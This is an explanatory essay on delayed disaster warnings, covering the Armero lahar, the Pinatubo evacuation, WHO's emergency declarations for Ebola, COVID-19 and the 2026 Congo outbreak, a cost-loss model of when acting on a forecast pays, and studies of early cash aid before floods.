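It was also unclear who was in command. Scientists monitored the volcano from Manizales, in the department of Caldas, while Armero was in Tolima. Tolima's committee could alert the police, the Red Cross and Civil Defense, but it relied on local officials to move people. Voight describes a chain of individuals and committees that had to make decisions in sequence. By February 1986, a hotline connected the volcano observatory to the office of the president, who was responsible for ordering evacuations.

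People disagree about how much the broken communications mattered. Augliere (2016), in *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars*, argues that the town could have escaped if communications had worked. Voight points out that several messages did arrive. Three organisations in Armero had probably received the afternoon alert, and the local Red Cross was probably in radio contact with Ibagué before 11. He concludes that the information was imperfect but sufficient, and that the will to act was missing. Voight has the better evidence about officials, but the storm and the power cuts probably mattered more to residents, many of whom were asleep.

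"Lack of will" may be unfair to some of the officials, who didn't understand what was coming. When people told the mayor about mud, he reportedly pictured something slow that would leave plenty of time. Others expected only ash, or a flood like a recent one that had done some damage. Officials with these expectations could hear every message and still see no reason to wake the town.

Concern about the consequences of a needless evacuation had shaped decisions well before that night. According to Voight, the national and local governments had chosen not to evacuate until the danger was certain. An evacuation in October might have lasted for months, and the government was short of money to house and feed people. Officials also worried about looters and guerrillas, and residents might have refused to go. Guadeloupe had set a discouraging precedent in 1976, when authorities moved 74,000 people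 and no major eruption followed. President Betancur already faced criticism for sending troops on 6 November against guerrillas who had seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, an assault that left about 100 people dead.

Waiting for certainty is defensible only if people can still get out after the eruption starts. On 11 November INGEOMINAS stated that Armero's residents could leave safely within two hours. The lahar took two hours and 21 minutes to arrive according to Augliere, which would have left 21 minutes to detect the eruption, decide to evacuate and warn everyone. Voight's timing would have left no time for these steps.

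Ruiz became active again in January 1986, when the disaster was recent and the scientists had better instruments. The authorities still took more than three hours to decide what to do and alert the public before about 15,000 people began leaving the valleys. No dangerous lahar came.

### Could a warning that night have worked?

In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) blames "cumulative human error", meaning misjudgment, indecision and bureaucratic shortsightedness. He thinks the government acted responsibly on the whole but took a calculated risk because it was unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The National Research Council concluded that telling people to leave their homes in darkness and rain for a fairly vague reason would not have worked.

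These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the council's finding concerns the hours before anyone had seen a mudflow, while Voight's covers the whole year. Once observers had seen the mudflow, there was a specific reason to leave. The council's own team estimated that local officials may have had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alert. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour, so an alert might have saved thousands.

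The deaths in Chinchiná are a reason for some caution about that estimate. The governor began broadcasting specific warnings about an hour before the lahar arrived, but about 1,800 people still died. Nobody knows how many people the broadcasts saved.

Preparation probably helps determine whether a town can evacuate in time. In 2008 another Colombian volcano, Nevado del Huila, erupted at 9:45 p.m., and more than 4,000 people evacuated the town of Belalcázar. A lahar swept through less than an hour later and killed no one, Augliere reports. This shows that a night evacuation at short notice is possible, though Belalcázar was much smaller than Armero and Colombia had spent two decades learning from the Armero disaster.

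Hall (1990), in *Chronology of the principal scientific and governmental actions*, cautions that the fumbling at Ruiz is apparent only in hindsight and might have happened anywhere. That is a fair defence of the officials who hesitated at seven in the evening, when the ash had stopped and the instruments gave no clear sign of what was coming, but the lack of warning in Armero after ten is harder to defend.

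### A successful evacuation at Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years, and many people living nearby did not believe it was a volcano. In August 1990, indigenous Aeta villagers, led by a Catholic nun, Sister Emma Fondevilla, reported rumbling and cracks in the ground. In the first official assessment, investigators from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) told local officials that the cause was not volcanic.

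Steam explosions began on 2 April 1991, and Sister Emma returned to PHIVOLCS the next day. This time the institute recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit as a precaution, and about 5,000 Aetas moved into camps. A small USGS team arrived on 23 April. In late May, measured emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that magma gives off, increased tenfold, which suggested that magma was rising.

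The scientists could not promise to predict an eruption, so on 13 May they introduced a five-level alert scale. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* (Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, 1996) describes how they used it.

| Level | Stated meaning | Date declared | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Unrest, but no eruption imminent | Not used before the eruption | None |
| **2** | Magma probably rising; could eventually erupt | 13 May | The 10 km recommendation stayed in place |
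| **3** | Eruption possible within two weeks | 5 June | About 10,000 Aetas moved to camps |
| **4** | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | Zambales province ordered people out to 20 km on the west side |
| **5** | Eruption in progress | 9 June | PHIVOLCS recommended 20 km on all sides; about 25,000 people had left by then |

14,500 Americans left Clark Air Base, at the volcano's eastern foot, on 10 June. The mayor of neighbouring Angeles City said they were overreacting. Large explosions began on 12 June. By the end of 14 June, PHIVOLCS had widened the recommended evacuation zone to 30 kilometres, and between 45,000 and 50,000 people were in camps, not counting those from Clark. The main eruption came the next day. Flows of hot ash and gas covered nearly the same area that the scientists' hazard map had marked.

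Punongbayan and colleagues put the death toll at 200 to 300 and estimate that more than 20,000 evacuees escaped certain death. Augliere's estimate of potential deaths is much lower, at about 5,000. Newhall (2021), in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, later counted about 400 deaths, most of them caused by roofs collapsing under ash that a typhoon had soaked. The scientists admit they did not stress this danger enough.

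The scientists were determined not to repeat Armero. They showed officials what a mudflow was, using a graphic video of volcanic hazards that Maurice Krafft had made in response to that disaster. President Corazon Aquino, governors, military commanders and villagers all saw it, and the scientists handed out perhaps 50 copies. Most audiences reacted with shock and disbelief, but the video slowly persuaded some sceptics.

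Raymundo Punongbayan, the director of PHIVOLCS, kept the message simple and played down the uncertainty, which sometimes made his colleagues uneasy. He alone could set the alert level, and civil defence officials and military commanders loosely tied their contingency plans to it. The alert levels gave officials something to plan around before anyone could predict an eruption, though one success is little evidence of how well they work elsewhere. The evacuation zones were plain circles that ignored the detail of the hazard map. A regional civil defence director had advised that people would most easily understand a circle drawn with a pencil on a string.

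The effort could easily have failed. The American aid agency took two weeks to approve the USGS mission, and did so only after phone calls and cables from the US ambassador. On 19 May an overseas expert, who had seen only part of the data, advised by fax that the earthquake swarm was "not very dangerous". The scientists set the advice aside because their gas measurements contradicted it. They could have taken a sudden fall in sulphur dioxide in early June as a sign that the magma had stalled. Officials planned a communications test for 8 June, but the crisis escalated before they could hold it.

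Even the declaration of level 5 was based on a mistake, because observers took something less dangerous for a flow of hot ash and gas. The error gave people extra days to leave. Newhall writes that Punongbayan could have lost his job if the volcano had gone quiet, and that a Philippine weather forecaster had lost theirs for a lesser error.

The warnings also did not reach many people. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 residents afterwards (*People's Response to Eruption Warning*) and found that 29 per cent had learned of the danger only when they saw the explosions on 12 June. Those explosions, which happened in clear weather, also convinced most of the remaining sceptics. Newhall believes more Aetas would have died if Pinatubo had gone straight to its main eruption, because people were still leaving early on 15 June.

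Some of the difference between Pinatubo and Armero was luck. Pinatubo's unrest escalated for more than a week before the first large explosions, while the instruments at Ruiz showed little change before the final day. But the Philippine authorities also accepted the risk of a needless evacuation, which the Colombian government had refused to do. They moved about 25,000 people before the large explosions began.

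## Why have international epidemic alarms come late?

An epidemic can spread across borders for months, and only the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can raise an international alarm. The alarm is formally called a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). In 2014 the director-general declared one for Ebola in West Africa 138 days after WHO had announced the outbreak. In 2026 her successor declared one for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo two days after a laboratory identified the virus, but the epidemic had killed more than 6,000 people by December.

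### What a declaration can and can't do

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind WHO's member states, an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) if it is extraordinary, endangers other countries by spreading across borders, and may need a coordinated international response. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies these conditions to the Congo epidemic. The outbreak was extraordinary partly because health workers were dying and the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Two travellers had already carried it to Kampala, the capital of Uganda. Establishing how far it had spread and containing it both required help from abroad.

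The director-general normally asks an emergency committee of outside experts for advice before deciding whether to declare an emergency. In 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus consulted the two governments and declared the emergency before any committee had met. He was the first director-general to do so (WHO 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

A declaration comes with recommendations that governments can legally ignore. It doesn't oblige any country to send doctors or money, and WHO still can't send a team into a country that refuses one. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts whom WHO appointed to review its response in West Africa, found that nearly a quarter of member states had restricted travel or trade in ways WHO had not recommended. These restrictions broke the regulations, but WHO had no real way to enforce them. A government that reported an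 outbreak could therefore expect to lose flights and trade, with no guarantee of help.

### West Africa in 2014

WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Ebola had broken out in Guinea. The first person had probably fallen ill the previous December, and 79 people had already died. Events inside WHO over the next few months are unusually well documented because the Associated Press obtained internal emails and memos, which it described in *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* (CBS News).

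A memo to WHO's Africa director on 25 March listed alarming signs: Guinea had never had Ebola before, health workers were dying, cases had appeared in the capital Conakry, and reports of infections were coming in from Liberia and Sierra Leone. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, emailed Geneva to ask for half a dozen experienced responders, with the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". His colleague Stella Chungong wrote that controlling the outbreak would require a drastic change of course. In public, a WHO spokesman was telling reporters that this outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

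That was a reasonable guess in early April. Ebola outbreaks before 2014 had infected only about 2,200 people in total, and WHO monitors some 800 disease outbreaks a year, most of which never make international news. Reported cases then fell. At the end of May, Liberia had recorded no new case since 9 April, and several experienced specialists expected the epidemic to burn out. But the counts were misleading, because frightened families were hiding the sick and Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases. Pierre Formenty, WHO's top Ebola expert in the region, had seen patients in Conakry with no known link to other cases. He warned that part of the epidemic was hidden and that it could restart at any time.

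By early June it was the largest Ebola outbreak on record. On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, wrote to Sylvie Briand, head of the epidemic diseases department, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration wouldn't help control the disease and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent a memo to the director-general, Margaret Chan. They thought cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

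Joanne Liu, the president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), urged Chan in person on 30 July to declare an emergency. Chan did so on 8 August, 65 days after the proposal from Africa. The committee was unanimous, and the affected countries had by then reported 932 deaths, according to the statement in ReliefWeb's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak an international emergency* (2014). The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Chan said afterwards that the first sign of a possible global emergency had come in late July, when a sick traveller flew from Liberia to Nigeria, but that is difficult to reconcile with the June memo.

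### Would an earlier declaration have helped?

WHO argued that the declaration mattered less than its critics thought. In an email to the Associated Press, apparently in March 2015, the agency complained that people confuse a PHEIC with its operational response, which it said had been strong from the start. But in July 2015 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration, and reported that WHO had activated its existing emergency procedures late because of its judgements about whether to declare. If that is right, the declaration and the operational response were linked within WHO. In its published response, WHO welcomed the report and didn't contest the finding.

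The declaration also seems to have brought outside help. Afterwards the United States promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals, Britain and France pledged clinics, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. Some of this might have come anyway, since the epidemic was also getting much worse. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola work, argued that the declaration mainly led governments to restrict travel. The panel's count of such restrictions supports him. But aid arrived along with the restrictions, and Briand's plan to rely on diplomacy had neither contained the epidemic nor brought enough aid. A declaration in June would probably have saved lives, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

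Chan could also have taken the milder step of convening an emergency committee without declaring a PHEIC. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) notes that she had done this nine times for MERS, a respiratory disease centred on the Arabian peninsula. Those meetings kept governments informed and gave them advice. She could have done the same for Ebola in April or June 2014, and the article criticises the panel for not asking why she didn't.

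### Did criticism over swine flu make WHO cautious?

One popular explanation for the delay is that WHO held back in 2014 to avoid a repeat of its embarrassment in 2009. In April of that year, Chan declared the first PHEIC, for H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. The virus was much milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and relying on advisers with ties to vaccine manufacturers. Many governments remembered H1N1 as a false alarm, even though it spread around the world and killed a great many people.

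The criticism of WHO is well documented. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which interviewed senior WHO staff, also named it as a cause of the delay in 2014. But the panel mentioned it in only one clause of a long list, alongside worries about challenging governments and harming their economies, and cited no document or witness for it. Two months earlier, the panel had admitted in its interim report that it still could not tell why warnings from May to July had failed, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

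In the emails that the Associated Press quoted, WHO officials worried about angering African governments, damaging economies and interfering with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. None of the quoted passages mentions H1N1. This is weak evidence against the theory that H1N1 left officials afraid of looking foolish, since officials rarely write down that fear.

Chan's other decisions are stronger evidence against a general fear of declaring. She declared a PHEIC for polio in May 2014, a month before her staff advised against one for Ebola, though polio was perhaps an easier case because WHO had a vaccine and an eradication programme to protect. Her repeated decisions not to declare one for MERS could reflect either caution or good judgment. The events of 2009 plausibly contributed to the delay, but this is an inference, and there is much better evidence for the fear of offending governments.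 Experiments can test whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings more generally.

A review after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic recommended reforms, including a $100 million crisis fund and a reserve of emergency health workers, but most of the reforms were never carried out. In *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (2016), a UN panel said it believed they could have saved thousands of lives during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. This link between H1N1 and Ebola doesn't depend on guessing what Chan was thinking, though the number of lives is only the panel's judgement.

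### COVID-19 and the lost month

With COVID-19, most of the delay came after the alarm. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. Several members thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC, which they considered too restrictive because the only options were yes or no. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level. Tedros followed its advice and waited. The committee met again on 30 January, and he declared an emergency that day, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China.

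WHO's member states later asked for an independent review. In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. It also called February 2020 a lost month, in which most governments waited instead of preparing hospitals and trying to contain the virus. Some countries acted quickly, particularly those that had experienced SARS, a related disease that spread through parts of Asia in 2003.

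Many governments took strong measures only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. That word had no legal force under the regulations, whereas the PHEIC did. The dispute over declaring the PHEIC had delayed it by eight days, but another 41 days passed before Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. An earlier PHEIC would have given these governments another week, and there is little reason to think they would have used it.

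### A higher alarm but no lower one

In 2015 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel recommended exploring an intermediate alert, so that WHO could warn other countries before an outbreak met the conditions for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO passed the idea to a review committee, and the COVID-19 committee raised it again in 2020. When member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, they left out a proposed lower level, the "early action alert", and added one above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect on 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is very likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

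The new level addresses the problem of February 2020, because there is now a more serious alarm for governments that ignore a PHEIC. It helps much less in a case like 2014, when the first alarm itself came late. A lower alert might have been easier to issue that June, since it would not have implied that anyone had lost control. But Fukuda and Briand had advised against even holding a meeting, so they might well have considered a minor alert hostile too. Other governments might also have responded with travel bans, which would have brought forward the harm that Guinea feared. Volcanologists have more experience with graded alerts, with mixed results.

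Clark has since made the broader criticism that any PHEIC comes too late for many people, as *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports. She was presenting the Independent Panel's review of mpox, a disease that had circulated in Africa for over 50 years before WHO declared an emergency in 2022. Wealthy countries responded by rolling out vaccines, but Congo, at the centre of the epidemic, had none. A new variant spread there in 2023, and WHO declared a second emergency in August 2024.

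### Congo in 2026

Congo declared an Ebola epidemic on 15 May 2026. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire virus behind most earlier outbreaks. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill around 24 April, but the epidemic had almost certainly begun long before. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, worked backwards from death counts and found it plausible that the virus had passed from an animal to a person in mid to late February. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, said that genetic sequencing also pointed to February and that some early patients had been misdiagnosed with malaria or typhoid, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

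Residents noticed before the authorities did. In a report dated 16 May, the day after the government's announcement, the Congolese Red Cross described widespread fear since 30 March in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, after a series of deaths with Ebola-like symptoms. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, cautions that nobody can prove this virus caused those deaths. The Red Cross report is therefore evidence that residents were worried, but not that anyone had clearly warned the health ministry in March.

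Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the head of Congo's national biomedical research institute, told NPR that the first samples reached a laboratory on 30 April and tested negative for Ebola (Michigan Public, 2026). The testing machine, GeneXpert, could detect only the Zaire virus. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) describes this test as the one responders had deployed most widely outside central laboratories in past outbreaks.

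Testing for Zaire first was sensible, because it had caused 15 of Congo's 16 previous outbreaks. The more serious mistake was accepting the negative result. Muyembe told Reuters, in a story reposted by MyJoyOnline, that the local laboratory set the samples aside when it should have sent them to Kinshasa, the capital, for further tests. When staff finally sent samples, they arrived at 17 degrees Celsius instead of 4, and the small quantities limited the number of tests. The laboratory had prepared for the familiar kind of Ebola, which fits Schelling's phrase "poverty of expectations."

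On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers in four days. A response team investigated on 13 May, and the Kinshasa laboratory confirmed Ebola two days later. WHO (2026), in its first report on the outbreak, blamed a "four-week detection gap", although its own dates are only about three weeks apart, and suggested that health workers had been slow to suspect Ebola. The tests on 30 April show that somebody suspected Ebola within six days of the health worker falling ill, so this explanation is less convincing for those weeks than for March and early April.

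The two Ebola epidemics reached WHO's attention in a remarkably similar state, and then the timing of the alarm differed completely.

| | West Africa | Congo |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable first human case** | December 2013 | February 2026 |
| **Officials announced Ebola** | 23 March 2014 | 15 May 2026 |
| **Deaths reported at that point** | 79 | 80 |
| **WHO declared a PHEIC** | 8 August 2014, 138 days later | 17 May 2026, 2 days later |
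| **Deaths reported at declaration** | 932 | 80 |
| **Later death toll** | More than 11,000 by the end | 6,209 by 2 December 2026, still rising |

Ebola took about three months to detect in both outbreaks. WHO had fixed the delay that the 2015 panel criticised, but detection had not become any faster. An early action alert would have made little difference in Congo, because even one issued on the day WHO heard about the unknown illness would have come only 12 days before the PHEIC.

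The response after 17 May was also too small. By 20 May Tedros had approved $3.9 million from WHO's emergency fund. Foreign aid cuts had already weakened disease surveillance in eastern Congo, and Lievin Bangali of the International Rescue Committee told Reuters that Ituri had virtually no protective kits for health workers. In August, three months after the alarm, some health workers were on strike over unpaid wages. Between 60 and 70 per cent of new cases were among people whom contact tracers weren't monitoring, so responders were still missing most chains of infection.

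Ebola contact tracing was still below target in December 2026. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December, with tracers following up 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week against a target of 95. An earlier WHO bulletin reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in three weeks had happened outside treatment centres, and called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. WHO and the African Union's health agency estimated that the next phase would cost $1.58 billion through May 2027, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026). Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that WHO was still calling for faster trials of vaccines and treatments in late November.

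Before 15 May, then, most of the delay was in detecting the outbreak, and the clearest avoidable part was the two weeks after the negative tests. Since then the main problem has been action, though the two problems are hard to separate, because responders who start with 246 suspected cases in a war zone need far more people and money than those who start with two.

Uganda started with two cases. A hospital took a sample from the country's first known patient on 11 May, and a laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus in it on 15 May. The government traced and quarantined contacts and postponed a religious festival that can draw up to two million people. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda in August for rapid control and noted that the country had found no new cases since 16 July. Uganda and Congo received the same international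 alarm on the same day, but Uganda's health workers had caught the virus early and could reach the people who had been exposed.

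## How certain must a forecast be before acting makes sense?

Donors in 2011, the Colombian government in 1985 and WHO's senior staff in June 2014 all waited until they were surer of the danger. Whether waiting was a mistake depends on how sure they needed to be. Meteorologists have had a simple way to calculate the necessary level of certainty since the 1920s. They mostly use it for everyday weather, but it also helps with floods and droughts.

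### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the mayor of the river town can evacuate the low streets at a cost, C. If the mayor does nothing and the flood comes, the town suffers a loss, L, that the evacuation would have prevented. Let p be the probability of the flood. Evacuating costs C whether or not the water comes. Doing nothing costs L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. Evacuating is the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or, dividing both sides by L, when

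p > C/L

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. Richardson derives this rule in *Predictability and economic value* and concludes that people with different ratios should use different probability thresholds for acting on the same forecast.

Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if a flood came. The mayor should evacuate when the chance of a flood is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. Over 20 nights with a 5 per cent forecast, one flood is expected, so never evacuating costs $20 million on average, the same as evacuating every night. If the forecast is 10 per cent, two floods are expected, so never evacuating costs $40 million on average, while evacuating every night still costs $20 million.

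Forecasts are well calibrated if floods follow 5 per cent of the 5 per cent forecasts, 10 per cent of the 10 per cent forecasts, and so on. With well-calibrated forecasts, 19 of every 20 evacuations that the mayor orders at exactly 5 per cent will be false alarms, even though neither the forecaster nor the mayor has made a mistake.

Ratios this low are common. Richardson cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a road authority should send out its lorries when the chance of ice reaches one in eight. The drought costs that Bailey compared imply that early action pays at a probability of about 33 per cent in Wajir and 13 per cent in southern Ethiopia, if it fully replaces a late emergency response. These thresholds are based only on aid budgets, and valuing the lives saved would lower them.

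### When blame sets the threshold

The official who decides usually doesn't pay C or suffer L, but may well be blamed for the outcome. Let F be the blame for acting needlessly and M the blame for a fatal delay. Acting brings blame F if the disaster doesn't happen, an average of (1 − p) × F. Waiting brings blame M if it does, an average of p × M. An official who cares only about avoiding blame will act when the second is larger, which works out as

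p > F/(F + M)

If needless action brings four times as much blame as delay, F is 4, M is 1 and the threshold is 80 per cent. When this official receives a correct forecast of 40 per cent, acting carries an average blame of 2.4 and waiting only 0.4, so the official waits. The town would lose 1 by evacuating and an average of 8 by waiting. The official therefore understands the forecast but ignores it, even though acting on it would leave the town better off by an average of 7.

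The values of F and M are invented, and most officials also care about preventing drownings. But donors' behaviour over Somalia suggests that the imbalance is realistic.

A better forecast may not persuade this official to evacuate, since even a 70 per cent chance is below the official's threshold of 80. To bring that threshold down to the town's 5 per cent, a fatal delay would have to bring 19 times as much blame as a needless evacuation. One way to shift the blame is pre-commitment, or deciding in advance what to do if a stated condition is met. If the council has already voted to evacuate at 5 per cent, F falls because a mayor who evacuates needlessly was following council policy, and M rises because a mayor who doesn't evacuate has to explain why.

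### Misses against false alarms

A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Suppose the town receives 1,000 well-calibrated forecasts over the years: 800 put the chance of a flood at 2 per cent, 120 at 10 per cent, 60 at 40 per cent and 20 at 90 per cent. Seventy floods follow. The table treats an evacuation order as the warning and keeps the costs of 1 and 20.

| Evacuate when the forecast exceeds | Evacuations | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
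|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0% (every time)** | 1,000 | 930 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **5%** | 200 | 146 | 16 | 520 |
| **30%** | 80 | 38 | 28 | 640 |
| **80%** | 20 | 2 | 52 | 1,060 |

The 80 per cent threshold looks the most accurate, with only two false alarms in 20 evacuations, but it costs more than evacuating every time. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the town needs better forecasts to reduce both.

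With the 5 per cent threshold, 73 per cent of evacuations are false alarms. The figure is below 95 per cent because many evacuations follow forecasts well above 5 per cent. Roulston and Smith (2004) explain this difference in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* and apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio of cost to loss is $60 to $600, or 0.1. The boy should therefore have cried wolf when the chance of a wolf was at least 10 per cent, and the villagers should have expected up to 90 per cent of his alarms to be false.

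Roulston and Smith then suppose that people comply less as false alarms become more common, which raises the best threshold above the cost-loss ratio. In one version of their model, the best threshold is about 58 per cent even when acting costs almost nothing. Britain's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60 per cent, for early warnings of severe weather. That version of the model assumes that strong forecasts are as common as weak ones, which is rarely true of disasters. When they made strong forecasts rare and people very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5 per cent. The model assumes that false alarms reduce compliance and doesn't show that they do.

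### Should the mayor wait for a better forecast?

Now suppose the mayor can wait three hours and learn for certain whether the flood is coming, but an evacuation by then would prevent only half the loss. Waiting costs nothing if the river stays down, but 11 if the flood comes, with 1 for the late evacuation and 10 for the damage that evacuation fails to prevent. The average cost of waiting is therefore 11 × p, while evacuating now costs 1, so the mayor should evacuate now only if p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

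At 6 per cent, it makes sense to wait, even though the basic rule favours evacuating. At 40 per cent, waiting brings a loss of 4.4 and is a bad mistake. Whether to wait depends on how much protection the delay gives up, and in Armero, waiting for certainty gave up nearly all of it.

Indicators involve the same trade-off between certainty and lead time. A leading indicator changes before the harm begins, and a lagging indicator confirms harm that has already begun. In a drought, the rainfall forecast comes first, then failed rains, rising grain prices, malnourished children and finally deaths. Each sign is usually stronger evidence than the one before, but leaves less time to help. The same indicator can lead for one group and lag for another. A reading of five metres at the river gauge is a leading indicator for the town but a lagging one for an already flooded village beside the gauge.

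Niger's government chose a point in the middle of this sequence. The World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash* describes a pilot that uses a satellite-based index of whether crops got enough water. If the index is 10 per cent below its long-term median at the end of the growing season, the government sends cash to affected households. By then the drought has damaged the crops, so the trigger hardly depends on a forecast, but the worst hunger is still months away. The first trigger came in November 2021, and payments began in March 2022. Even with that gap, the World Bank puts the response three to five months ahead of conventional aid.

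Bailey suggests instead that forecasters project the malnutrition and death rates that donors respond to. Donors would get this evidence earlier, although a projected death rate is much easier to dispute than a measured one.

The mayor can also take some measures and hold off on others. Putting bus drivers on standby might mean a loss of 0.02 and, by saving an hour later, prevent a loss of 2, so it is worthwhile once the forecast reaches 1 per cent. Moving frail patients out of the hospital might mean a loss of 4, because the journey is dangerous, and prevent a loss of 10, so it is worthwhile only once the forecast reaches 40 per cent. At 10 per cent, the mayor should call the drivers and clear the low streets but leave the patients where they are. If the forecast then improves, the drivers can go home.

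Bailey recommends that aid agencies plan for droughts in much the same way, starting with "no regret" measures that are worthwhile even if the crisis never comes. Bailey's follow-up report adds a crisis calendar, which marks when each kind of help is useful and whether an agency can still deliver it in time. Officials may take the cheap first steps and treat them as a substitute for the expensive ones.

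### How anticipatory action works

Anticipatory action is aid or protection that people receive based on a forecast, before the harm occurs. It needs an indicator, a threshold, an agreed plan and money already set aside. The UN piloted this approach in Bangladesh in July 2020, as *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

The indicator was the flood forecast for a gauging station on the Jamuna River, with two thresholds. The first required a better-than-even chance, ten days ahead, that the flow would stay above a level the river reaches about once in five years for three days. The second required the five-day forecast to show water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Under the plan, WFP would send poor households 4,500 taka each by mobile phone, enough for about two weeks' food. The money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response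 Fund.

The river forecast passed the first threshold on 4 July, and WFP began telephoning households to check their details, which cost little and did not commit anyone to paying. The forecast passed the second threshold on 11 July, and the first payments went out three days later. WFP eventually paid 23,434 households, and the money arrived an average of seven days before the water peaked in their area. For the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

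### What early cash achieved

The 2020 pilot wasn't randomised, but it happened to create a comparison group. WFP had time to hire only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on its lists without a working bKash account got nothing. Ten to twelve weeks after the transfers, Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded.

Children ate at least three meals on the previous day in about 84 per cent of the selected households and 80 per cent of the excluded ones. Life satisfaction was 18.7 per cent higher in the selected households, though the difference was only between 2.0 and 2.4 on a ten-point scale. About 21 per cent of selected households had moved their livestock to safety, compared with 17 per cent of the others, and the selected households lost somewhat fewer animals and crops. The most striking result comes from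 a smaller survey five months after the transfers, in which 29 per cent of excluded households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. The cash reduced that likelihood by 62 per cent.

People may misremember after five months. The households with working accounts were slightly better educated, but the gains in meals and life satisfaction held among people with no schooling. Pople and colleagues had no survey from before the flood to rule out other differences. A bigger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show whether the same money would have done as much good a month later.

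In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash early or late. Each household received $115 in Nepal or $41 in Bangladesh, whether they were paid early or late. The early group in Bangladesh got the money two days before the flood peaked. In Nepal, early payments started two days after the peak, so "early" there meant fast relief. The late groups waited between a month and six weeks.

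Before the late payments arrived, the groups paid early scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet and relied 6.8 per cent less on ways of coping with food shortages. Their life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.10 standard deviations lower. The diet result was statistically weak, and in Bangladesh alone it wasn't significant. Once everyone had been paid, the groups looked much the same. Christian and colleagues count this as a clear gain, because the households paid early had a better few weeks and were no worse off later.

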